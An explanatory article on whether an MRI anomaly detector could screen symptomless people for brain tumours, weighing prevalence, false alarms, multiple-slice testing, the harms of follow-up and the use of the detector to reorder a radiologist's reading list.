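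The prevalence also depends on what the readers count. In *Incidental findings on 3 T neuroimaging*, a study of 3,589 people, 0.7% had a meningioma but 12.3% had some abnormality of the pituitary, the hormone gland under the brain. A detector that flagged all of those abnormalities would be correct in a sense, but nearly useless. At the other extreme, UK Biobank, a British health study, counted only diagnoses likely to shorten life or seriously harm it. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) followed up UK Biobank's first 1,000 imaging volunteers, more than 94% of whom completed the brain scan. Three volunteers, about 0.3%, had a brain tumour that met this standard, two in the pituitary and one a meningioma pressing on the brainstem.

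### Most of them were watched

The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Norway. In *Incidental Intracranial Findings and Their Clinical Impact* (2016), Håberg, Hammer and colleagues scanned 1,006 people aged 50 to 66 and found 14 previously unknown tumours.

| Tumour | Number | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 10 | 2, by surgery |
| Pituitary tumour | 2 | none |
| Vestibular schwannoma (on the balance nerve) | 1 | 1, by focused radiation |
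| Glioma | 1 | 1, by surgery, repeated three years later |

Doctors followed the other ten people without treating them. The share treated was smaller in Rotterdam, where Sunny and colleagues report that 91 of the 143 people with a meningioma went to a specialist and 15 needed an intervention. Bos and colleagues found that most of the untreated meningiomas stayed the same size during follow-up of up to nine years.

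The Norwegian scans also show how hard it is, even for experts, to tell whether an alarm is true. Two senior neuroradiologists read every scan. They were right about all ten meningiomas they suspected, but wrong about 12 of the 13 suspected gliomas. Of those 12 people, six had scarring or age-related white-matter spots, two had cysts, and four had lesions that doctors could call benign only after at least three more rounds of imaging over two years.

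Gibson, Paul and colleagues (2018) found only five studies that had followed people up systematically for their meta-analysis, *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging*. Of the 234 people followed, 48 had a serious final diagnosis and 69 did not. The remaining 117 had no settled diagnosis, mostly because doctors were still monitoring them.

### Ten thousand people

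Suppose a programme scans 10,000 people without symptoms, of whom 0.5% have a tumour. This rate is close to the pooled rate for meningiomas and to the rate for all tumours at age 20. Suppose also that the detector with its statistical test raises a false alarm in 5% of people without a tumour and has a power of 0.28, the figure for brain slices in the DAL-Test experiment.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
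|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| No tumour | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 512 | 9,488 | 10,000 |

Of the 512 alarms, 14 (2.7%) are true. An alarm therefore raises a person's chance of having a tumour more than fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.7%, while a clear result lowers it only slightly, to 0.38%.

For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only 14 false alarms alongside the 14 true ones. With 9,950 tumour-free scans, that is a false-positive rate of 0.14%, about one thirty-fifth of the usual 5%.

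An operator can't get there just by choosing a stricter cut-off, because that also lowers the power. Suppose the scores of people with and without a tumour follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with a power of 28% at a false-positive rate of 5% then has a power of only 2.7% at 0.14%. The programme would find one tumour, perhaps two, among about 15 alarms, and miss the other tumours. Under the same assumption, keeping the power at 28% would require raising the detector's AUROC over whole scans from 0.77 to about 0.95.

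### The borrowed power figure

The 28% comes from single slices of patients in a tumour challenge, and it may be far too high for the tumours that screening finds. The Norwegian meningiomas measured from a few millimetres to 29 mm. A sphere 29 mm across has a volume of 12.8 cm³, while the median tumour among the MIRTO test patients was 91.7 cm³. The three reconstruction detectors in that study found at most 7% of the lesions smaller than about 17 cm³. Some of those lesions were probably small outlying parts of a larger glioma, so they are only roughly comparable to a lone meningioma. However, a detector built on better scans, or on several scan types at once, could do better than 28%.

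The table gives the share of alarms that are true across a range of powers, at the prevalence for three ages in Sunny and colleagues' model. The false-positive rate is 5% throughout.

| Prevalence | Power 7% | Power 28% | Power 60% | Power 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (age 20) | 0.7% | 2.7% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| 1.5% (age 60) | 2.1% | 7.9% | 15% | 23% |
| 3.4% (age 80) | 4.7% | 16% | 30% | 41% |

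Even if a detector caught every tumour, most of its alarms would be false in all three groups. At a prevalence of 0.5%, its false-positive rate would have to be 0.5% for half of its alarms to be true. If it caught 7% of tumours, the rate would have to be 0.035%, or between three and four false alarms in the whole programme.

At a power of 28%, the share of true alarms rises about sixfold from the first row to the last, but the real gain from scanning only older people would be smaller. All eight detectors in the Tübingen benchmark flagged more healthy tissue as people aged, so a false-positive rate of 5% in a mixed-age group would probably be higher at 80. Most of the extra tumours at that age are also meningiomas, and doctors leave most of those untreated.

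### One hundred and forty slices

The example treats the detector's result as one test per person, as in the experiment that supplied its numbers, where Katsuoka and colleagues tested one slice from each scan. A programme that did the same would miss any tumour at another level of the brain. In the 3 T study, incidental meningiomas had an average largest diameter of 15 mm. A tumour of that size crosses about 15 of the 140 slices in a scan, so a single fixed slice would include roughly one in nine such tumours. At a power of 28%, the 50 tumours would then produce one or two true alarms, alongside the same 498 false ones.

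Testing every slice at 5% detects the other tumours, but it produces an average of seven false alarms per tumour-free scan, or about 70,000 across the programme. If the slices were independent, 99.9% of people without a tumour would have at least one false alarm, although in practice the alarms would cluster in fewer people. In the worst case, nearly everybody has an alarm and the positive predictive value drops to the prevalence, 0.5%, the same as flagging people at random.

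A Bonferroni correction for 140 slices, which is valid however strongly the slices are correlated, lowers the cut-off for each slice to 0.00036. Under the two-bell-curve assumption, power on a single slice falls from 28% to about 1%. The chance of catching a tumour that crosses 15 slices would be about 14% if the slices were independent, and not much above 1% if they were nearly identical. The programme would therefore find between one and seven of the 50 tumours, still with up to 498 false alarms.

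Testing fewer slices makes the correction less strict. Testing every tenth slice means 14 tests, with a cut-off of 0.0036 and a power of about 5% per slice. A tumour 15 mm across would cross one or two of those slices, but one 5 mm across would fall between them half the time. Alternatively, a single conformal p-value for the whole scan needs no correction, but calibrating it for a false-positive rate of 0.14% takes about 710 healthy scans from the same scanner.

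### What the alarms cost

A radiologist would check each alarm before anybody contacted the person. UK Biobank ran a very similar process, with radiographers (the staff who operate the scanners) in place of the detector. If they happened to notice something worrying in a scan of the brain, heart or body, they passed it to a radiologist. Independently, radiologists read all the images from the same 1,000 people.

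| | Radiographers first | Radiologists read everything |
|---|---|---|
| People passed to a radiologist | 66 | 1,000 |
| People told of a possible serious finding | 18 | 179 |
| Serious final diagnosis | 5 | 21 |
| No serious diagnosis confirmed | 13 | 158 |

The radiographers flagged 6.6% of people and caught 24% of the serious disease, close to the imagined detector's 5.1% and 28%. The radiologists' second look then cut the false alarms from 61 to 13. If radiologists removed the detector's false alarms at the same rate and never dismissed a real tumour, the false alarms would fall from 498 to about 106, and 12% of the alarms that reached people would be true.

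Among the UK Biobank volunteers whose finding proved not to be serious, 78% had further imaging and 8% had an invasive procedure or an operation. At those rates, about 83 of the 106 people with false alarms would have further imaging and nine would have one of these procedures. The brain figures would differ, because most of the UK Biobank findings were in the heart or abdomen, and a brain biopsy is more serious than most biopsies. At the treatment rates in Rotterdam and Norway, between one and four of the 14 people with true alarms would be treated.

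Gibson and colleagues also found that about 13% of those without a serious diagnosis reported an effect on their own or their family's emotional wellbeing. The family doctors who responded judged that 34 of 75 had suffered net harm, yet 126 of 129 were glad to have been told. Morris and colleagues list other harms, including the loss of a driving licence, life insurance or a job. They cite a Japanese screening study that spent $24,733 for each person found to have an abnormality that needed further evaluation.

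Another 36 tumours would raise no alarm. At the same treatment rates, four to ten of those people would have been treated if their tumours had been found. The harm from a missed tumour depends on its type. Morris and colleagues estimate that about 94% of symptomless meningiomas stay symptomless. Håberg and colleagues note that nobody has shown that incidental detection improves survival, but they cite evidence that early, extensive surgery does so for slow-growing gliomas. Missing a glioma is therefore the more serious error, and gliomas are also the tumours that the Norwegian neuroradiologists found hardest to tell from harmless spots.

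Gibson and colleagues defend the radiographers' filter for a research study because, they argue, a missed disease leaves people no worse off than before the scan, while a false alarm can harm them. The argument is weaker for a screening programme, which invites people in order to find disease. After a clear result, someone may also put off seeing a doctor about a new headache. Morris and colleagues concluded that the overall benefit of screening healthy people with brain MRI was unproved. Their conclusion was about scans read by radiologists, who miss far fewer tumours than the detector in this example.

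### Reordering the reading list

All of this assumes that radiologists look only at the scans the detector flags. They could instead read all 10,000 scans and use the detector only to put the flagged ones first. A false alarm would then delay other scans slightly but would not lead to a biopsy.

False-positive rates that would ruin a screening test are useful for deciding which scans to read first. Suppose the programme has a backlog of 10,000 scans and its radiologists read 50 a day, so that the average scan waits 100 working days. If they read the 512 flagged scans first, the 14 flagged tumours wait about five days on average and the 36 others wait 105, which brings the average for all 50 tumours down to 77 days. If the cut-off is loosened until the detector flags 20% of people without a tumour, it catches 59% of the tumours on the bell-curve assumption. The average wait for a tumour then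 falls to 61 days, even though only 1.5% of the alarms are true.

The programme could go further by dropping the cut-off and sorting the whole list by score. A scan with a tumour would then wait, on average, behind a share of the tumour-free scans equal to 1 minus the AUROC. With an AUROC of 0.81, the average wait for these scans would be 38 days. AUROC over whole scans is therefore close to the right measure for a reading list, although it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

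That figure comes from one of the few recent tests on routine hospital scans. In *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on normal scans to catch unsuitable images before automated software used them to plan radiotherapy. They tested it on 255 brain MRI scans with annotated abnormalities and 30 normal ones, and obtained an AUROC of 0.81 (confidence interval 0.74 to 0.87).

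The test is a poor guide to screening for several reasons. Where an abnormality had a box drawn around it, Kadhim and colleagues scored the slice with the largest box, but a new scan would have no boxes to guide that choice. Only 28 of the 255 abnormalities were masses, while 88 were signs of earlier surgery or other treatment, which a screening programme would already know about. The 30 normal scans are too few to measure a low false-positive rate. Even if the detector had flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. Kadhim and colleagues note that earlier work paid limited attention to the burden of false positives, and Mahé and colleagues say the 33 studies they reviewed included little validation on outside data.

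The value of a shorter wait also depends on who is on the list. In people without symptoms, most tumours are slow-growing meningiomas, and cutting the wait from five months to two seldom matters. On a hospital list it can matter a great deal, and tumours are more common there. If 10% of patients had one, 38% of alarms would be true at the original example's power and 5% false-positive rate. But a hospital list also contains strokes, scars and swelling, and a detector that flags those too could move an old scar ahead of a fresh bleed.

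Reordering is safe only if radiologists read the scans at the bottom of the list as carefully as those at the top. The absence of an alarm is no reason to read less carefully, since 0.38% of people without one have a tumour, compared with 0.5% overall. Radiologists might still do so, and AUROC doesn't measure this. A reader study could measure it by having radiologists read the same scans with and without the detector's ordering and comparing what they miss and how long they take.

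UK Biobank's comparison is a good model for a prospective trial because it used both ways of reading on the same people, and neither group of readers knew the other's opinion. A trial of a tumour detector would have to be much larger. Estimating a power of 28% to within 10 percentage points requires about 78 people with a tumour, which means scanning roughly 15,600 people at a prevalence of 0.5%.
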